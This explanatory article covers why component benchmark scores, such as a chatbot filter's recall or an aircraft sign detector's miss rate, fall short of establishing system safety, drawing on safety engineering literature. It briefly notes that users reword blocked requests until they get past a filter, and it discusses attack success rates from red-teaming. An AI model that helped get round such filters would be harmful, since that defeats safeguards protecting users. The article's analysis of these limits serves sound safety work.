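# How component benchmark scores are used to claim that AI systems are safe

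## Components, systems and the claims made about them

A component benchmark score measures how well one part of a larger system performs on a fixed set of test cases. The part may be the pedestrian detector in a car, the software that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan, or the AI model behind a chatbot. Companies, researchers and regulators often cite such scores as evidence that the whole system is safe, and sometimes they are right to. Whether they are right depends on the rest of the system and where it is used, which a test of the part alone usually does not cover.

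Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot to block harmful requests. The filter catches 99% of them on a test set, and the company announces that the chatbot is now safe. The figure may be correct, but the company has not said how many harmful requests arrive, so readers cannot tell whether the filter misses one a year or a thousand a week. Nor has it compared its test requests with the ones real users send, and some users will reword a blocked request until it gets through. It also has not said what happens after a miss, when the model behind the filter may refuse anyway or answer in full. Finally, the score does not cover harms the filter does not look for, such as bad medical advice in reply to an innocent question.

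### Component and system

A component is one part of a system that engineers can test on its own, such as an object detector, a content filter or the AI model itself. The system is the component plus the other software, hardware, people and procedures it works with where it is used. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the results. A system safety claim is a statement that the system, as used, will cause no more than an acceptable amount of harm. In the example, the filter is the component, 99% is its benchmark score, and "the chatbot is safe" is the system safety claim.

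*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions, and found the boundary between an AI model and an AI system ambiguous. It proposes that a model consists of an architecture and its trained parameters, and that a system consists of the model plus other parts, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The preamble to the EU AI Act similarly treats models as essential components of AI systems that become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The distinction can determine who is held responsible for harm. In a Chinese case the paper recounts, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because the parts they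 had built around the model had elicited the obscene output.

Safety engineers usually define a system to include more than its software and interface. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have long experience with aircraft and other critical systems, list too narrow a system boundary among the causes of failure. An analyst who looks only at the equipment or the algorithm misses the operators who misread it and the customers who use it in ways its makers never planned.

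### What the common scores measure

A filter like the one in the example typically scores each request by how harmful it looks, and the operator picks a threshold above which the filter blocks requests. The table shows invented results for 1,000 test requests, 100 of them harmful, when the operator blocks everything that scores medium or high.

| Filter's score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Result |
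|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 3 | Blocked |
| Medium | 9 | 15 | Blocked |
| Low | 1 | 882 | Let through |
| Total | 100 | 900 | |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches, here 99 of 100, or 99%. The miss rate is the remainder, 1%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The filter blocked 117 requests, of which 99 were harmful, so its precision is about 85%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.91.

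Precision and F1 depend on both the filter and the mix of cases in the test. If the test had held 9,000 harmless requests of the same kind instead of 900, the filter would have blocked 180 of them. Precision would have fallen to 35% and F1 to 0.52, while recall would have stayed at 99%. The share of harmful cases in actual use, called the base rate, is often far lower than the share in a test set.

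AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the filter ranks cases, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Each of the 90 high-scoring harmful requests scores higher than 897 harmless ones and ties with 3, which contributes 90 × 898.5 = 80,865. The nine medium ones add 9 × 889.5 = 8,005.5, and the single low one adds 441. Dividing the total by 90,000 gives an AUROC of 0.992. If an operator blocked only the high-scoring requests, recall would fall to 90%, but the AUROC would stay the same.

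Researchers who test attacks on AI models mostly report an attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. If the 100 harmful requests are the attacks and getting past the filter counts as success, the rate is 1%, the same as the miss rate. But the rate depends on what testers choose to count. If they count only the attacks that draw a harmful answer from the model behind the filter, the same table could give a rate of zero. If they allow many tries per request and keep the best, the rate could be far higher than 1%. An attack success rate can therefore describe a component or something closer to a system, and readers have to check which one it describes.

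### Why engineers call safety a property of the system

All of these figures resemble what engineers call reliability. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson argues that the two are different properties and that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety," although many engineers assume that increasing reliability also increases safety.

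Her main example of reliable parts in an accident is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so testing each separately against those requirements would have found no fault. The designers had missed the interaction between them. People's decisions can interact in the same way. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge and 193 people died, those in charge of ship design, harbour design, cargo and scheduling had each made reasonable decisions on the information they had, without knowing how those decisions would combine.

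The surroundings can also make an unreliable part harmless. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) attribute the safety of air traffic control partly to the ample spacing between aircraft, which gives controllers time to correct their mistakes. The US National Academies apply the idea to machine learning in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), concluding that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers have to allow for that. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and approach. This makes the car safer without improving the detector's score, and it may give the system a better view.

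Leveson therefore argues that a statement about the "safety of the valve" in a chemical plant is meaningless without information about the plant. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability on a bench but can't judge its safety without knowing the pipes, the chemicals and the people nearby. Aviation regulators work on this basis. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. They add that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The faults lay in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty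 sensor. This record comes from an industry that checks its components slowly and at great expense. Nobody can yet check a learned component as thoroughly, so an AI system can fail because of bad components as well as bad interactions.

Work on the most capable AI models has mostly started with the model rather than its application. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts safety engineers, who assess a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather, with frontier AI researchers, who typically ask whether a model would explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the second approach in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). Their best example is a phishing email, whose text is ordinary, perhaps a reminder about a deadline with a link to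 click. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model is never given, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They make exceptions for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and consider their argument weaker for failures other than misuse.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), points out that some safeguards do belong inside the model. It disagrees with the essay less than the titles suggest, because the reply is about where to put safeguards and the essay is mainly about where safety can be assessed. A developer can have good reason to train a model to refuse certain requests and still be unable to conclude from the refusal rate that a product built on the model is safe.

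### Safety cases, certification arguments and system cards

Component scores reach the people who rely on them through a few kinds of document. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it for regulators and whoever decides whether the system may enter service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare organisations have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. In the older industries, a team begins the safety case at the start of development and maintains it until the system goes out of use. Component test results usually support one low-level claim among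 many in the argument.

A manufacturer writes a certification argument for a narrower purpose, to show a regulator that a product meets the rules for its type. The National Academies place certification and documentation last in their sequence, after engineers have identified hazards, estimated risks, set safety requirements and tested against them. By the time the regulator reads a component's test result, the manufacturer should have stated which hazard the component guards against and how well it needs to perform.

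A system card is the report an AI company publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. It developed from the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed as a standard report on a single model, for developers comparing models, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the ground that risk arises in the whole system, so a report on the model alone is not enough. Companies now use the two names loosely, but OpenAI distinguished them when it released two models for anyone to download. It titled the report *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) because other people would build the systems around the models, and it warned that some of those people would need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

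Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that a model's safety results depend on the system around it. The two products have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic notes in each section which one it tested. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The results improved when Anthropic ran the test on claude.ai, where it adds standing safety instructions to every conversation. Anyone who quotes either result therefore has to say which setup produced it.

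Customers, journalists and outside researchers read these cards, some of them critically. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little prominence to safety regressions beneath a reassuring headline. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a system or model card that discloses the required information also satisfies California's requirement that developers of frontier models publish transparency reports.

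### False scores, wrong properties and stretched claims

The filter company could go wrong in several ways, which critics of benchmarks often fail to distinguish. Its score could be false. Perhaps the test requests leaked into the filter's training data, or the labellers made mistakes, so the true recall on those kinds of request is 90%.

The score could also accurately measure the wrong property. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example in which a tester defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", measures it precisely, and learns nothing about safety. Real cases are subtler. If every harmful request in the test uses an obviously violent word, the 99% score measures recognition of violent words. A test has construct validity if it measures the property its makers say it measures.

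The remaining fault is to take a true score on the right property and treat it as establishing a claim about the whole system. Companies do this when they cite a component score as proof of safety, and it is the hardest of these faults to notice because every number involved is correct. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented comparison in which one method of attack succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. The test shows that the first method succeeded more often, but the judgment that it is better needs further support that the result carries over to other attacks and that the success rate captures what "better" means. Similarly, "the filter caught 99%" describes a test result, while "the chatbot is safe" is an evaluation that needs further support. A company can correct a false score by rerunning the test properly, and a wrong property by writing a new test, but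 improving the filter's test cannot correct this fault because the missing evidence is about everything around the filter.

### Why people use component scores anyway

Component scores remain popular for good reasons. A team can run a benchmark overnight, at little cost and with no risk to anyone, and repeat it after each change. A trial of the whole system takes time, needs users and carries some risk of harm. Fixed test cases also let a buyer compare products from different makers, if the makers ran the test the same way. For learned components, there is often little other evidence, because engineers can rarely prove in advance how a large neural network will behave. Verification therefore "is forced to rely on testing," as the National Academies put it.

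A general-purpose model has no single setting in which to test it before release. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that its developer does not know the setting, the surrounding software or the other safeguards, and so has to leave hazard analysis to whoever builds an application. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people also believe safety is a property of the model partly because the belief is convenient. If it were true, companies could settle the question of safety before release and everyone would know whom to hold liable.

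The scores still have some value as safety evidence. Aircraft makers expect the metal in a part to be of high quality whatever the part is for, and Bloomfield and Rushby see much of today's testing of AI software as assurance of this general kind. The builder of an application needs to know how often a filter misses what it should catch, much as an aircraft designer needs to know the strength of an alloy. That figure supports a claim about the system's safety only if six further conditions, or links, hold. The first calculation starts with the acceptable amount of harm and works back to the score the component would need.

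## Deriving a detector's required score from a safety target

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center made this calculation for an aircraft braking aid that looks for "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. A neural network searches each image from a forward-facing camera, and a simple rule alerts the crew once the network has found a sign often enough. The aid can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert. He adapted this illustrative example from the 2024 case study *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*.

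### From the hazard to a recall of 90%

The hazard is that the aircraft enters somewhere it should not, such as a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or a road that crosses the airfield. Pilots are the main barrier against this because they look for the signs themselves and slow down near restricted areas. The alert is there in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a failure of the alert as minor, and aviation guidance accepts a minor failure with a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

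Other parts of the alerting chain can fail too, so the detector gets only part of that allowance. Engineers divide the allowance using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole. The detector's share is 4 in 10,000 per flight. An aircraft encounters two of these signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure. The safety target is then that the detector's probability of failing to confirm a sign is at most 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

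The number of images per sign depends on the aircraft's movement. It taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, and the detector has to work from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and braking takes about 20 more. That leaves the detector roughly 19 metres, or a little over a second. It processes 12 images in that time, and the rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, consecutive or not. The alert therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

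If *m* is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and each image is an independent trial, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose the k missed images from the 12. With a recall of 90%, m is 0.1. The first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.0000468, and the other five terms add 0.0000034. The total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows. Pai finds that a miss rate of 12.4% would meet the target exactly, and sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

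So on these assumptions, a detector that misses a sign in one image out of ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000, because the confirmation rule allows for misses in some images. If the rule required 5 detections, the detector would need a recall of about 82%, and if it required 7, about 91%. The earlier case study required 5 detections and accepted a recall of 81% because it used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial. By the binomial formula, a system with that detector would miss 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

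### When the misses fall on the same signs

The weak point is the assumption of independence. The 12 images show the same sign within about a second, in the same light and through the same lens, so if the network misses a faded sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. Every row of the table has 90% recall, and only the spread of the misses differs. The patterns in all rows but the first are invented.

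| How the misses fall | Signs not confirmed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 10% of the images of every sign | 5 in 100,000 | A quarter of it |
| In 5% of images by day and 30% at night, with a fifth of signs met at night | 8 in 1,000 | Nearly 40 times |
| 1% of signs missed in every image, the other misses independent | 1 in 100 | 50 times |
| All on the same signs | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

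In the third row, the network never detects 1% of signs, which accounts for one percentage point of the 10% miss rate. It misses the other 99% of signs about 9.1% of the time, and the confirmation rule compensates for nearly all of those misses. The rule cannot help with the 1%, because a sign that the network always misses never collects six detections. In the second row, the network can detect every sign but misses more of them at night, and nearly 4% of night-time signs go unconfirmed.

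Assuming independence also makes strict targets look easy to meet. Under the formula, a target a hundred times stricter would raise the required recall only from about 88% to about 94%. But if some signs are invisible to the network, no rule for combining images will let it meet the stricter target. Even the original target allows only about 1.5 such signs in 10,000, and a group that small would lower the measured recall by less than 0.02 percentage points.

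### Why the model can set a requirement but not verify it

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. They form a correlated series, and the network has no randomness or memory, so its answers are as correlated as its inputs. Pai still uses the binomial model because the aim is to set requirements. A network that behaves randomly lies somewhere between one that is always right and one that is always wrong, and requirements derived for the random case meet the target by construction. Engineers then have to use real, correlated images to check whether a detector meets those requirements. They cannot use the binomial model for this check because its central assumption, independence, would be false.

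This defence works better for Pai's full list of ten requirements than for the recall figure alone. The first requirement is the safety target itself, a failure probability below 2 in 10,000 for the whole sequence of images. A detector that missed 1% of signs in every image would pass the recall requirement but fail this one. A manufacturer who quoted only "90% recall, as derived from the safety target" would miss the problem, which testing against all ten requirements would reveal.

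Pai also calculates how large a test would have to be. A team needs at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent samples to show that the measured error rate is within ε of the true one, except with probability δ. Pai sets δ at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between the 10% requirement and the 12.4% limit, and gets 26,393 samples. The bound is conservative by design, and Pai notes that other methods could give a smaller number if their assumptions hold.

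The choice of sample matters more. A team could reach 26,393 images with only 2,200 signs by counting all 12 images of each, but those images would not be independent. Taking one image from each of 26,393 sign encounters would give a sound estimate of the average miss rate, but it would not show whether misses on the same sign tend to occur together. To test the target directly, the team would have to run whole approaches and count the signs that went unconfirmed. By a standard rule, it would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure for 95% confidence.

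A manufacturer citing the 90% as evidence that the alert is safe would have to establish six links between the score and that claim. The same six links apply to a car's pedestrian detector or a chatbot's filter.

### The metric matches the hazard

Recall is the right kind of score for Pai's purpose because an aircraft enters a restricted area when the detector misses a sign. Precision would count false alarms, which contribute to a different hazard. The evidence linking a score to a hazard is a hazard analysis that traces each dangerous event to a particular kind of error, together with a score that counts that error.

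In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) show how specific the score may have to be. They studied a car approaching a stopped vehicle, and counted only the images in which the detector missed the vehicle directly ahead. Ordinary recall would have given the same weight to missing a parked car far off to the side. They wrote the paper because existing safety arguments did not derive the detector's required score from the safety target. In one published template, the top claim was about crashes per million miles and a claim near the bottom was that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but nothing connected the two.

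A detector can also meet a target for one kind of error by making more of another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined detectors that find cars using lidar, a laser sensor, and discard detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The performance target capped the average share of wrong detections at 1%. Where a threshold carried over from other conditions met that target, the detector kept at most 29% of its correct detections. A vehicle relying on it would rarely have braked for a nonexistent car but would have ignored most real ones. A low share of wrong detections is therefore evidence of safety only when the manufacturer also reports the share of real objects that the detector keeps.

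### Test conditions match use

Pai's 90% has to hold at the airports where the aircraft will taxi, with their weather, lighting and signs. To show that it does, testers need to describe the conditions of use and how common each one is, draw test cases in the same proportions, and report separate results for every condition that might matter.

One overall score can hide the effect of a change in conditions. When Patel and Jung applied a threshold set in clear weather to rainy scenes, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, but the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%. A manufacturer relying on AUROC would have missed this increase, because AUROC does not depend on how common wrong detections are, and they were more common in the rain. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the whole cause.

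Rare conditions need their own test data. Salay and colleagues had 1,479 test images of ordinary scenes and only 67 of crowded ones. The measured miss rate was lower in the crowded scenes, 4.5% against 5.2%. But with so few images, the true rate could have been as high as 11%, and crowded scenes contributed almost 90% of the calculated upper limit on dangerous sequences of misses. More images of crowds would have improved the safety argument more than a better detector would have.

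The required score also depends on how accurate the test labels are. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) describe a stop-sign detector that must have a miss rate below 0.2%. On 100,000 test images, 0.2% is 200 misses, but the detector must miss fewer than 149 to show with 99.99% confidence that it meets the target. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label could hide a miss, the limit drops to fewer than 64.

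### The dependence between errors is known

The 12 images break this link. A team can establish it by following the same sign or car through a whole encounter, recording how long the detector loses it, and counting encounters instead of images. The team also needs to know why the misses happen, since the cause determines whether they occur together. Salay and colleagues point out that raindrops may disturb each image separately, while an unusually reflective car will cause problems in every image.

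In their example, the car has up to 55 images in which to see the stopped vehicle, and a crash requires at least 14 misses. Assuming independent misses, they calculate a crash probability of at most about 1 in 90,000 for an ordinary scene, but they admit that the assumption fails for unusual cars. If one stopped car in 10,000 were so unusual that the detector never saw it, the probability would be about ten times as high.

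Researchers still assume that detections in different images are independent because this makes the mathematics easy. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) makes this assumption and treats recall as the chance of detection in each image. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) had already called the standard version of the assumption unrealistic, because detections close together in time are highly correlated. Simulations suggest that the pattern of misses can matter more than their number. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues had a simulated car follow another vehicle while they removed detections. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further improvement made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger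 effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

Dependence between images also reduces the amount of evidence. Patel and Jung ran 240 checks of whether a threshold chosen in one condition still met its limit in another. When they counted every image as independent, 168 of the checks gave a definite answer. When they counted each continuous recording once, as the dependence requires, only 5 did. Most of the apparent certainty had come from counting near-copies as separate evidence. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that assuming independent tests can make an assessment of a nuclear protection system "extremely optimistic". According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the error ranges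 from almost nothing to too much to ignore, so an engineer can't know its size without checking.

A chatbot user may deliberately make the filter's failures dependent by reusing a wording that got past it. Separate safeguards can also fail together for similar reasons.

### The rest of the system acts correctly and in time

Confirming a sign improves safety only if the pilot then brakes. Pai's calculation depends on the warning system passing on the alert, the pilot reacting within three seconds, and the brakes delivering the expected deceleration. Evidence that these conditions hold comes from testing the whole chain with realistic detector errors and from measuring reaction times.

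Piazzoni and colleagues found failures that no detector score could have revealed. In one scenario, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the simulated car failed even when it was given the pedestrian's exact position, so the fault was in the software that controlled the driving. In another, the car detected a pedestrian crossing the road in every image but repeatedly failed to recognise them as the same person. It therefore could not work out the pedestrian's speed, did not predict the collision and did not brake. The researchers designed this second test to reproduce a failure in a fatal 2018 accident involving an experimental self-driving car.

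How good the component has to be also depends on the role people play in the system. Schumann, in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, describes three versions of a similar runway-sign classifier. If it only informs a pilot who stays fully in charge, its developers can work to level D, the second-lowest of aviation's five levels of rigour. If it monitors the pilot and can trigger an emergency stop, they need level C, and if the aircraft taxis by itself, they need level A or B. All three versions could use the same network. Pai's lenient target therefore depends on an attentive pilot, and would no longer be justified if pilots came to trust the alert and looked out of the window less.

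The rest of the system can also lower the score a detector needs. Kläs and colleagues suppose that their stop-sign detector flags 85 of roughly 200 dangerous misses as doubtful. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, they count only 30% of such misses as caught, which raises the permitted miss rate from 0.15% to 0.21%. The higher rate is justified only if the car responds to the flag, for instance by slowing down or handing over to the driver.

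### Other routes to harm are covered

Pai's calculation covers only one kind of failure, in which a "no entry" sign is present but goes unconfirmed. It assumes that the camera works, that no data are corrupted in transit and that nothing in view could be mistaken for a "no entry" sign. It leaves out false positives, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic.

The omission affects the choice of rule. If only missed signs counted, the best rule would be to confirm a sign after a single detection, and a recall of 51% would then meet the target under the independence assumption. But that rule would also turn every stray detection into an alert. A crew that receives many false alerts may brake for no reason, or may learn to ignore alerts, including those for real signs.

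The other omission is robustness, meaning performance on disturbed or abnormal images. Pai holds that the description of normal use should include such images and that the permitted miss rate should eventually be divided between them and ordinary images, but leaves the method to future work.

To establish this link, a manufacturer needs to list the ways the system can cause harm, give each a share of the total allowance, and reserve some of the allowance for harms the list misses. Salay and colleagues suggest how to estimate this reserve for cars. A US government catalogue of the situations that precede crashes covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so an analysis built on it could reserve 0.6% for the rest. That figure comes from human drivers, and self-driving cars may crash in ways that human drivers do not.

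### The claim is limited in time and rechecked after changes

The 90% applies to one version of the network and one set of images. Pai notes that the miss rate may drift as the inputs change, and can be treated as constant only while the conditions of use are stable. A manufacturer can meet this condition by stating which version, conditions and period a claim covers, monitoring the system in use, and repeating the tests when the network, camera or surroundings change.

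Kläs and colleagues estimate how often their detector will be used outside its intended conditions. It is meant for public roads in Germany, but a car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. As a worst case, they assume the detector always fails outside those conditions. The share of use outside them grows over time, and by the time it reaches 0.05%, the permitted miss rate inside them has fallen from 0.2% to 0.15%. Checking the car's position by satellite would detect most border crossings, so the permitted miss rate could rise part of the way back. The check would not detect a new sign design, and Kläs and colleagues see no sound way to measure how well more general detectors of unfamiliar input perform.

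In the structure that Salay and colleagues propose, rechecking a retrained detector requires new results only for the lowest-level claims about its errors. The claims above them, up to the top-level one, are then recalculated from those results. The hazard analysis remains unchanged, provided the car's task and surroundings are the same.

### Working upwards from failure rates in use

Whereas Pai works down from the target to the component, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works up from a finished classifier. The method relies on the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. It multiplies the failure rate for each kind of input by that kind's share of use, then adds the results to get the overall failure rate.

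The sign detector's weighted average miss rate depends on the share of signs it encounters at night. It misses 5% of images by day and 30% at night, so if a fifth of the signs are encountered at night, the average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. At an airport with twice the share of night traffic, the same detector misses 15% and no longer meets Pai's requirement.

Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate from collected data how often inputs fall into each cell, test the classifier on many slightly different inputs within each cell, and combine the two sets of estimates and their uncertainties. In a simple demonstration with points on a square, divided into 62,500 cells, the average failure rate across cells was 0.30%. Weighted by how often inputs fell into each cell, it was 0.49%, because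 the classifier made its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were common.

The ordinary test error in that demonstration was 1.8%, well above both figures. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, but their method may also underestimate errors. Where a cell contains no data, they accept the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label, so a classifier that is consistently wrong across such a cell looks nearly perfect there. They also assume that the collected data reflect actual use, but concede that this assumption may not hold because developers usually gather training data in balanced proportions. Photographs have far too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the image data and test only a sample.

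This route directly addresses the match between test and use, and partly addresses robustness, which Pai leaves out. It does not solve the problem of the 12 images, because its definition of the failure rate assumes that successive inputs are independent. Knowing the failure rate also does not settle whether it is low enough, so Dong and colleagues, too, use a fault tree. Their example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables and could come too close to one if it misidentified it. They suggest basing the robot's safety target on the record of the human divers and remote operators who now do this work, but warn that the statistics may be lacking and urge the industry to start collecting them.

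## What test counts, robustness certificates and layered safeguards can show

Pai's alert needs about 15,000 approaches without a failure because of a calculation that limits what any test of this kind can show. If a system fails a share *p* of independent trials, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 95% describes the test, which a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

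Suppose a company sends its chatbot 3,000 prompts and the chatbot handles every one safely. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot would fail 10,000 times in a day of 10 million similar requests, but would still have a one in 20 chance of passing this test. Near-copies add little evidence, as with Pai's 12 images of one sign. If testers made all 3,000 prompts by filling in 100 templates, the bound may be nearer 3%.

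### One failure in a billion hours

Passenger aircraft have a far stricter target, most often quoted as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that the target is met would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

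*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines ways around this number and finds none that work for flight software. Testing many copies at once still takes too long. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure.

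Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with the records of six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

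Littlewood and Strigini explain why finding and fixing faults improves a program's reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total test time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

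The calculation depends on the number of inputs and only indirectly on hours, so long tests can be practical for systems that receive few inputs. If a system receives one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time drops to 16 days. This doesn't help with a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it might help with an emergency shutdown system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that marks its results are correct. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. How much a test can show depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can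 afford.

Their 1993 argument also works in Bayesian statistics, where an observer starts with a belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours would require watching it run without failure for a billion hours. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000 must have got nearly all of that confidence from somewhere else. A good development record could be a source, but it is weak evidence, because after ten successful projects with the same method, similar reasoning still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one falls short.

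### Driving without a death

Self-driving cars made the problem familiar outside engineering. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate were close to the human one, estimating it to within 20%, rather than only putting a limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

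Measuring the rate of more common events takes far less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Fleets have already driven far enough to compare crash rates. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that the company had reached 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, and that it estimated human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over that distance. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure is for driving without a single death, and a count of injuries cannot replace a count of deaths.

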